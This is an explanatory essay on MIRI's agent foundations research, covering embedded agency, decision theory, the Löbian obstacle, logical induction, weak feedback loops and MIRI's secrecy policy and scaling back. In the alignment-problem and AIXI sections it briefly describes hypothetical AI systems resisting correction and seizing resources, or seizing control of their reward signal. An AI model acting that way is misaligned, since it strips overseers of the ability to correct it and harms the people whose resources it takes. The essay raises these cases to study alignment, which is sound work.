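# Weak feedback loops and MIRI's retreat from agent foundations research

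## Agent foundations research at MIRI

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of how an agent should reason and decide, including when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent is anything that models its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a future machine. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes the field as an attempt to make fuzzy concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimization rigorous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made this its main work in 2013. According to MIRI's newsletter, MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways at the end of June 2024, after the two people who had set up the team grew pessimistic that such work would yield enough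 in time. Much of the argument about the programme concerns whether its researchers had a good way to tell if they were making progress.

### MIRI and the alignment problem

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By MIRI's account, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong once he looked into it, and the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Agent foundations research came next, and aimed to understand smarter-than-human systems rather than build one. MIRI (2016) wanted a deeper and more formal understanding of such systems so that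 the wider research community would be better placed to design safe ones.

The alignment problem is how to make a very capable AI system do what people want. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argue that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take resources people are using and to resist correction. Their example is a machine built to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Understanding what its designers meant would not stop the machine, just as knowing that sex evolved for reproduction does not stop people from using contraceptives.

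That 2014 paper was MIRI's research agenda, and it covered three tasks: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, specifying a good goal, and making the agent tolerate correction by its programmers. The agenda's name for the first task is highly reliable agent design (HRAD). HRAD had the most problems that researchers could start on immediately, and it is the part that outside reviewers later assessed.

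MIRI chose its problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler (MIRI, 2015). Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, and in MIRI's view the obstacle is a missing idea, which more computing power would not supply. Some other tasks do have a solution, at least on paper. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that simpler hypotheses count for more. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run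 AIXI, but it shows what a solution looks like when the goal is a score that arrives from outside. It does not solve the diamond problem, because its hypotheses are black boxes with nothing inside them labelled "carbon atom", and because an agent that maximises a score does best by seizing control of whatever issues the score.

### The four topics of HRAD

*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) gives the clearest outside description of the programme. Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that funded MIRI. He describes highly reliable agent design (HRAD) as research that tries to set out from first principles how an agent should reason and decide, leaving out nothing essential. He lists four HRAD topics and notes that there are others.

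**Epistemology** is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, acts on it only through a controller and can hold all of it in mind. A real agent is inside its world and smaller than it, so it cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about that world. Standard Bayesian reasoning, however, starts from a list of complete hypotheses and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts. Even AIXI's list lacks the true hypothesis if the world contains a second AIXI, because the list includes only environments that some program can compute or at least approximate from below, and AIXI is too powerful to be one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that theorems that assume the true hypothesis is on the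 list then no longer apply.

**Decision theory** studies what makes an action the best one available when other parts of the world may mirror or predict the agent's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the agent does better by cooperating. But an agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed when it compares its own options, so it betrays. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that accounts for the logical connection between the two players. They ask whether that connection still holds if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

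Demski and Garrabrant discuss a starker case, the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs: if it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5. The clause about the $5 is then true, and so is the clause about the $10, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this much about itself. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, states that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P outright. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

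□(□P → P) → □P

The proof of P therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 gives that action probability zero, so it has to divide by zero to work out what would follow from taking it.

**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but are too hard to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe the uncertainty of someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not that of someone who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out. This is because the theory assumes that reasoners see every consequence of their beliefs. Almost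 all practical reasoning resembles the case with the blueprint, as when a programmer has a piece of code in front of her and wonders what it will do.

**Vingean reflection** concerns trust in an agent smarter than oneself. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard such an agent is for people to predict. Suppose an AI is about to build a more capable successor. It cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, since an AI able to do that would already be as smart. It has to rely on a general argument, and the natural one is that the successor reasons as the AI does, the AI's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's is sound too. This argument fails in formal logic. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound.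 Logicians have also shown that such a system becomes inconsistent if its own soundness is added as an axiom. MIRI wanted chosen properties to be preserved when an agent modifies itself or builds a successor, which it called "tiling".

Dewey adds that the answers should fit together into a full description of an AI system that reasons and acts in pursuit of some goal in the world. The description would leave out efficiency and might be an expanded version of AIXI. Ideally, it would come with an explanation of why no other description would work.

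### Why a theory was supposed to help

MIRI's case for theory starts from the claim that testing alone would not be enough to show that a machine smarter than its testers is safe. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search by trial and variation, to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would never have seen this behaviour if they had run the search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A smarter search process could find stranger solutions, and a formal understanding of why a system should work is meant to cover situations that no tester thought of.

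Dewey and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down why MIRI thought HRAD was so important. He settled on a simple version of the argument, though he doubted that HRAD would prove very useful. In this version, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it passes a certain level of capability. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. The safe course is therefore to understand such a system before building it.

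Soares, replying beneath Dewey's essay, called this a decent summary but rephrased the step about minor mistakes. He worried that early design choices that look small could make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them with a decision in the C programming language in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte (a "null-terminated" string) instead of storing the text's length at the front. A program that copies text without checking its length can run past the memory reserved for it, and attackers exploit this. Decades later the choice remains a major source of software vulnerabilities because so much software depends on it. Soares thought a serious flaw in an advanced AI would most often produce a system that failed to work, or one so plainly misaligned that nobody would release it. He feared that a team would see its system was misaligned and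 have no idea how to fix it in reasonable time. He did not claim that the system's code must be free of bugs or come with a proof of safety.

He also denied any one-to-one match between research problems and disasters. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because it expected any system that reasons about the physical world to face it, and expected a general understanding to help with many failures at once. It did not have in mind a particular accident that the theory would prevent. Its favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. The designers of Deep Blue, the program that later beat the world champion, needed the idea of searching the whole tree, even though the program did not do so.

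MIRI later named this kind of gain "deconfusion". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares explains it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he could learn the coherent concepts that others had worked out since then. He thought that "optimization" and "aiming" a system at a goal were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

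Supporters of HRAD did not all make the same argument, however, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four. They label them as follows:

- *Incidental utility*: the work has some value for safety, with no claim that it should come before other research.
- *Deconfusion*: without clearer concepts of agency there is no hope of aligning advanced AI.
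- *Precise specification*: a theory can be exact enough to let people build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- *Prediction*: a theory can be exact enough to show roughly how any agent will behave, including one that grew out of opaque machine learning.

Rice and Manheim distinguish the last two in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory under which P(x) holds for at least one advanced system (∃x), while prediction requires P(x) for all of them (∀x), which is far more demanding. They found several people at MIRI making the deconfusion argument and none making the prediction argument, although some critics seem to have read MIRI that way. The distinction affects how the work can be judged. Work meant to specify an agent can be judged when somebody tries to build the agent. Deconfusion work isn't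 meant to yield a particular product, and on Rice and Manheim's account it could succeed with an imprecise theory or with no final theory at all.

### Feedback loops and drift

A feedback loop in research consists of doing a piece of work, getting a signal of whether it was right, and using that signal to choose what to do next. The loop is weak when the signal is slow, noisy or absent.

Machine learning has short feedback loops. A researcher changes the way a program learns to label photographs, trains it for a few hours and counts how many new photographs it labels correctly. She keeps the change only if the count goes up. The score can be misleading, since the test photographs may differ from those the program will be used on, but she gets it the same day and it does not depend on her opinion of the idea.

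In 2016, MIRI's team proposed a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, with a result called logical induction. Researchers can prove theorems from such a definition and check each other's proofs, but this doesn't settle whether the definition captures what "good reasoning" meant in the first place. A colleague may think of a puzzle that breaks the definition, which is useful feedback, but nobody can predict when that will happen. The most important test is whether the definition helps someone align a powerful machine, and that test has to wait until such a machine exists.

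In the meantime, research may drift, meaning that it keeps producing results without getting closer to its goal and no signal shows this. Even careful researchers can drift this way. If a definition is subtly wrong, ten theorems that follow from it will all be true, and each will look like an advance. Drift is different from slow progress, since a programme can move slowly in the right direction. A weak feedback loop makes drift hard to rule out, but it does not prove that a programme has drifted.

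MIRI knew that agent foundations had weak feedback loops. Without a formal understanding of a problem, Soares wrote in the 2015 essay, "we may not be able to tell when we're making progress". He meant this as a reason to develop the theory, and it is a fair one, but it also implies that researchers still developing the theory can't reliably tell how close they are. Demski and Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science, which works forward from curiosity and confusion, and most other alignment research to engineering, which works backward from what a system must do. Starting from curiosity and confusion gives researchers a way to choose questions, and much good science has started this way, but it leaves open how they would notice that they were going in the wrong direction.

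By 2018 MIRI was running a separate programme that built software to test its researchers' intuitions. MIRI wrote that this newer work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, so it felt able to relax somewhat its earlier requirement that recruits match its existing researchers extremely closely in research taste.

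## How theoretical work on agency is checked

Agent foundations researchers can find their mistakes in several ways, although the field has nothing like a test score. They can check a proof, look for a counterexample to a definition, or prove that no system could meet some set of aims. They can also ask whether several properties they wanted follow from a single definition, whether outsiders use the work, and whether it helps anyone build a system. These checks catch different faults and vary widely in how much time and effort they take. The times given here are rough.

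| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A claim that does not follow from the definitions | A definition that misses its target | Hours to months of specialists' time |
| Counterexample | A definition that gives a plainly wrong answer in some case | Faults for which nobody has thought of a case | Minutes to check, but an unpredictable wait to find; cheap |
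| Impossibility theorem | A set of aims that no system can meet together | Whether a slightly weaker set would be good enough | Months or years to find, then as quick to check as any proof |
| Several wanted properties from one definition | A definition patched together to fit a single case | Anything missing from the list of wanted properties | Years of work by a small team |
| Use by outsiders | Work that interests only the group behind it | Whether the work helps with alignment | Years; costs the effort of publishing and explaining |
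| Application to a built system | A theory that does not help, or that predicts wrongly | How a far more capable system would behave | Has to wait for a suitable system; the most expensive |

### Proofs, counterexamples and impossibility theorems

A valid proof gives near certainty. Other specialists can confirm a short proof in an afternoon. Long proofs, including those written by AI systems, can be confirmed with a proof assistant such as Lean, which is software that mechanically checks formally written proofs. But no proof can establish whether a definition captures the informal concept its author had in mind, which is called definitional adequacy.

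According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a major obstacle in the study of logical uncertainty is not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers therefore list desiderata, the features that good reasoning ought to have, and compare each proposal with the list.

Researchers often test a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples. For example, ordinary probability theory could be proposed as a definition of good reasoning. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies every true statement, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A reasoner who obeys the theory must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, before she has calculated anything. Nobody can reason like that, so the theory is a poor definition of good reasoning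 for anyone with limited time to think.

Under a second proposal, a reasoner's beliefs need only become logically consistent in the limit, after unlimited thinking. Abram Demski published an algorithm with this property in 2012. The property is desirable, but a very crude method achieves much of it. The method gives every statement probability 0, works through all possible proofs, and changes a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit it gives every theorem probability 1, but it never makes a sensible guess about anything still unproved, and sensible guesses were the reason for studying logical uncertainty. This counterexample, which anyone can check in a minute, shows that getting the theorems right in the end is not enough.

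An impossibility theorem rules out much more at once. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that no method of assigning probabilities has all four of these desirable features: a computer can at least approximate it, it is never certain of a statement without proof, it is consistent in a weak sense, and it becomes certain of a true general law as more and more of the law's instances are observed. The theorem showed that no computer could approximate an attractive method that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed that same year. Researchers can therefore stop looking for a method with all four features and decide which one to give up, though the theorem does not establish which one matters least.

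### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI found a result of this kind in its own work on tiling, described in a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Yudkowsky announced an early draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The most straightforward way of formalising this fails because of Löb's theorem.

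Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal, G. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. With □ once more for "it is provable that", the agent's reasoning would have to go like this:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it has a proof that *b* leads to G, which is to say □(*b* → G).
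2. Since the agent cannot foresee which action its successor will choose, it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor does will lead to G.
3. From the successor's design, the agent knows that any action the successor takes will come with a proof. To conclude that the action really does lead to G, it must get from "there is a proof that *b* leads to G" to "*b* leads to G". So it needs □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every possible *b*.
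4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. Put "*b* → G" in place of φ. The system now proves that *b* leads to G, for every action *b*, including those that would wreck any chance of achieving G.

A system that proves every action good is useless for choosing between actions. If the system's proofs are reliable, the agent cannot obtain the general assurance in step 3, only assurance about actions it has already proved good. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments in mathematics, draws the same conclusion about proof systems in general. A proof system can prove that it is reliable about a statement only when it can already prove the statement. But an agent that could prove in advance that each of its successor's possible actions was good would have little need of the successor.

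Löb's theorem is surprisingly strong, but its proof is short. Suppose the system proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ is provable". Any formal language that can express arithmetic contains a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ is provable, the system can also prove that ψ is provable, and from these two facts it can prove φ. So the system proves □ψ → □φ. Together with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. The system has therefore proved ψ, so it can prove □ψ, and from □ψ → φ it gets φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the argument to three standard rules about provability, combined with self-referential sentences. Any logic that avoids the obstacle has to give up at least one of these.

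One obvious way around the obstacle is for the agent to give its successor a weaker proof system, one that the agent's own system can prove reliable. But that successor must then give a still weaker system to its own successor, and so on. Each generation therefore loses some reasoning power, when the goal is for the agents to improve.

Theory gave a clear negative result here. A natural design for trust between agents does not work, more computing power would not fix it, and a logician can confirm this in a day without building anything. But the result applies only to agents that act on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had recently succeeded by moving away from logic-based systems and towards statistical learning. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not arise for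 agents that reason with probabilities. The paper also sketches some positive tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that reasoners might similarly avoid the obstacle if their conclusions are estimates that they may later withdraw. A critic and a defender of the tiling work could therefore agree that the proof was correct but disagree about whether a proof-based agent was an adequate model of advanced AI, and so about whether the result mattered.

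### Logical induction

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty produced a positive result in "Logical Induction", a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. It builds on a traditional argument for probability theory, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that a person's beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker can offer her a "Dutch book". This is a set of bets she is willing to accept but that will lose her money whatever happens. The standard is too strict for anyone who is not all-knowing, because a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that she doesn't can take her money. "Logical Induction" requires only that no bettor with limited computing time be able to win unlimited money without risking unlimited losses.

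The formal version replaces the bookmaker with a stock market. A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each giving every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price on day *n*, written P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ), serves as the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A *deductive process* runs alongside the market and slowly adds proved sentences to a list D<sub>*n*</sub>. On day *n* the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

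A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices so far. An efficient trader must compute its strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change never makes them jump.

To see how well a trader is doing, take every way of marking sentences true or false that D<sub>*n*</sub> has not yet ruled out. Each of these is a "world" W, and the trader's cash and shares have a definite value in it. Write T<sub>*i*</sub> for the trades of day *i*. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

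{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>*n*</sub>) : *n* ≥ 1, W consistent with D<sub>*n*</sub> }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader has risked a limited sum. Afterwards it makes 50 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without determining whether a sentence is true. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30. A trader who buys ten shares of each spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, those shares are worth at least $10 in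 every remaining world.

The continuity rule deals with paradoxes. For example, a sentence might amount to "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would place an order at every price, so the market could not settle. If the trader's orders change continuously with the price, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

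Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a range of budgets, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On each day *n*, it searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain no more than 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so the combined trader does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, so none can.

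The paper proves other properties the same way, by showing that a trader could get rich if a logical inductor lacked them. If the price of a sentence kept swinging up and down, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. The most impressive result is that prices can reflect a pattern long before each case is proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the only way to confirm it for input *n* is to run the program for a very long time. The claims "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, one for each *n*, and all of them are provable. If the market kept underpricing them, a trader could repeatedly buy one cheaply, wait for its proof and collect the dollar. The price of the *n*th claim on day *n* must therefore approach $1 as *n* grows, even if the proof is another million days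 away. Where no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices reflect frequencies instead. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

Logical inductors also learn accurate probabilities for statements about their own current probabilities, and they expect their later beliefs to be better than their present ones. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe this as the inductors' strong trust in their own reasoning, which the kind of agents Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied cannot have.

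Until then, researchers had made progress on one part of the problem at a time. Demski's algorithm became consistent in the limit. Paul Christiano and colleagues had formalised a reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs in 2013, and MIRI tried in two 2016 papers to define what it means to learn a statistical pattern such as the one in the digits of π. "Logical Induction" lists 17 desiderata. MIRI designed its algorithm to meet two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and ten more turned out to follow from these. This makes logical induction an unusually good example of several desired properties following from one definition. Many of the desiderata come from philosophers and logicians who wrote decades before MIRI took up the subject, so MIRI did not invent the list to suit its own definition.

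Still, each of the ten properties holds because some efficient trader would profit if it failed, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If good reasoning also has features whose absence no efficient trader could profit from, the definition may miss all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their definition captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logic, and they acknowledge that others may disagree about how well it meets some of the desiderata.

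Several of the gaps are serious:

- The guarantees hold only in the limit, or after a delay that no general method can calculate. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor could therefore give nonsense probabilities for its first billion days.
- The algorithm is far too slow to use. It also cannot concentrate on the question at hand, because it has no means of deciding what to think about next.
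- It does not become certain of a general law by seeing more and more instances. This is the feature it gives up in view of Sawin and Demski's theorem.
- It offers no guarantee of sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof of 1994, a logical inductor's probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, and nothing ensures that its beliefs about what would follow are reasonable.

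The last gap matters most for agent foundations. An agent whose behaviour follows from its source code faces the same difficulty whenever it works out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take, as in the five-and-ten problem. MIRI wanted a theory of logical uncertainty partly to help with such decisions, but the criterion did not resolve this difficulty.

The mathematics of logical induction is about as secure as a result can be. For any deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion, and every such market has the properties in the paper. It is much less certain that the criterion is the right one. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that run in polynomial time partly because this class is mathematically convenient, and they say that a market built from faster, simpler traders would work in the same way but have fewer of the properties. They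 compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run, but whose basic idea of weighing up many predictors is now common in statistics and machine learning. If logical induction followed the same course, its value would lie in the practical methods it inspired. They also suggest an experiment: choose a narrow domain and a collection of simple, fast traders, find approximately stable prices by standard methods, and test how well the result learns logical patterns. Such an experiment would have had a much shorter feedback loop than the theory did, although success in a narrow domain would still be little evidence about aligning a powerful machine.

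### Use by outsiders and in built systems

Researchers outside a group can check its ideas in a way the group cannot, because they have their own problems to solve and no particular reason to be lenient. The Löbian obstacle passed this check to some extent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* addressed it in 2013, the same year Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it. One of the paper's suggestions is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only as an assistant that proves theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may change. Eleven years later, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argued that the obstacle affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief. It claims that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics and so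 cannot describe an agent that reasons about itself, and it proposes two replacement logics.

These papers are good evidence that the obstacle is a real problem that interests people beyond MIRI. They are weaker evidence that solving it would make AI safer, since a logician can find it worthwhile for reasons unrelated to safety. The evidence also came slowly. A team deciding what to do in 2014 would have had to wait ten years, most of its existence, for the 2024 paper.

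A lack of outside interest is even harder to interpret. When MIRI raised funds in 2016, it pointed to discussions of logical induction on two mathematics blogs. A commenter replied that the bloggers were already within MIRI's circle, and that most outward signs, such as academic endorsement and collaboration with industry, gave little evidence that MIRI was doing good research. A member of MIRI's staff had explained that the institute existed partly to do work that academic incentives do not reward, and that some of its results were useful but not suited to academic outreach. Both points are reasonable, but if a group does not try very hard to interest outsiders, their indifference is weak evidence about the quality of its work. Outside interest is no check at all on work that a group keeps secret, and Demski later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secretive research lacks feedback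 loops that public research has.

Application to a built system was still a long way off, but in 2015 MIRI set itself an intermediate target. It adopted what it called a very ambitious benchmark, to develop a fully "naturalized" AIXI by 2020, meaning a theory as complete as Hutter's for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI thought logical induction was a promising step towards this, but in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still described the central problems of such an agent as unsolved. The target was also another theory, so if somebody had announced a naturalized AIXI in 2020, other researchers would have had to judge whether it deserved the name. Missing the date could show that progress was slower than MIRI had hoped, but not whether it was in the right direction.

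### How much a favourable verdict is worth

Without decisive tests, researchers depend heavily on one another's judgement, which may be only weak evidence of whether the work is good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a line of research is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewers favour a good line 60% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, each favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the line is good by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each unfavourable verdict multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

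| Evidence (illustration only) | Calculation | Odds that the line is good |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable verdict | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Ten favourable verdicts from independent reviewers | 1.2<sup>10</sup> | About 6 to 1 |
| Six favourable and four unfavourable verdicts from independent reviewers | 1.2<sup>6</sup> × 0.8<sup>4</sup> | About 1.2 to 1 |
| Ten favourable verdicts from reviewers who share one taste | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 |
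| One pass on a test that good lines pass 95% of the time and bad lines 5% | 0.95/0.05 | 19 to 1 |

Ten reviewers who all agree are therefore less informative than one good test, and it would take 17 to be more informative. Such agreement will also be rare. Even if the line of research is good, ten reviewers will on average split six to four in its favour, which leaves the odds almost where one favourable verdict would have put them.

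The calculation for ten favourable verdicts assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all share one taste and would always reach the same verdict, ten verdicts are no more evidence than one. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. MIRI's early insistence on recruits who shared its researchers' taste probably made it easier for them to work together, but it also made their agreement weaker evidence. Outside reviewers, such as those the Open Philanthropy Project commissioned to assess MIRI's papers in 2016, are less likely to share a group's blind spots, though academics from one field may also share a taste.

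Correct proofs do not help determine whether a line of research is on course. If research that has drifted produces valid theorems just as often as research that is on course, even a hundred valid theorems leave the odds unchanged. An impossibility theorem can change the odds far more, but only for the approach it covers. The Löbian obstacle was close to decisive against agents that trust their successors by proof, but it barely changed the odds for the rest of agent foundations.

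## The reasons MIRI gave for scaling back

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI ran its agent foundations programme alongside a set of engineering-heavy projects, which it called its new research directions and mostly kept private. It gave up the private projects as its main effort in December 2020. Three and a half years later it parted with the agent foundations team, and it explained that decision separately.

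| Period | Agent foundations | 2017-initiated research directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | MIRI's main research | Benya Fallenstein starts a forerunner around 2015 |
| 2017–2020 | Continues alongside the newer work | MIRI's largest focus |
| December 2020 | Continues | MIRI announces that the work has largely failed |
| 2021–2022 | The team stays the same size, and MIRI makes no effort to expand it | MIRI supports the work on a smaller scale |
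| January 2024 | MIRI expects to give policy and communications priority over research | The same |
| June 2024 | MIRI and the team part ways | – |

### The private programme

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) presented the newer programme as a different way to tackle the same confusions. Its researchers wanted to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks, with a new low-level basis for optimization designed from the start so that people could understand and align it. They also built software for experiments on particular alignment problems. The programme appealed to MIRI partly because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up its earlier research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician.

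The new work gave quick feedback on details. Soares told applicants that they would get clear answers to questions such as "did my code type-check?", meaning whether the software's parts fit together as declared, and "do we have a proof?". But he acknowledged that, for the moment, people had to rely mostly on abstract argument, and little on working demonstrations, to judge whether a result had made anyone less confused. Code can pass these checks and still be part of a mistaken approach. So the programme got faster feedback than agent foundations on small steps, but not clearly on its overall direction.

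### The case for secrecy, and Demski's reply

In its 2018 update, MIRI also announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. By 2020 most of MIRI's research outside the new programme was also private by default, and MIRI (2020) warned that its published work was not representative of its research as a whole.

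Soares argued for the policy partly because MIRI was in a hurry, and its researchers could make progress faster if they did not have to explain and justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He thought outsiders would lose little, because MIRI's current work was at best like the hundreds of pages of notes that the physicist Michael Faraday wrote on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same ideas in a few equations, and most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares had also found that people who read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood what the research was for.

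Soares also worried that a better theory of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He gave two examples of how theories affect technology. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for each calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. This doesn't make anything faster, and a theory of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An alignment theory could resemble either, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which ideas an insight would lead to.

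This worry was already affecting the research. MIRI's researchers, including Soares, reported that they flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They also reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea and discuss it with colleagues before considering whether it was safe to publish. These reports are decent evidence that secrecy made thinking feel easier, but they don't establish that the ideas were better. Colleagues with similar research tastes may be slow to notice if the ideas haven't improved.

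Soares also listed drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and help researchers elsewhere, would have the trouble of keeping secrets, and would get less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other scientists. He planned to offset some of the recruitment problem and was not very worried about failing to help others, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks, including the lost feedback, "in full". He still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

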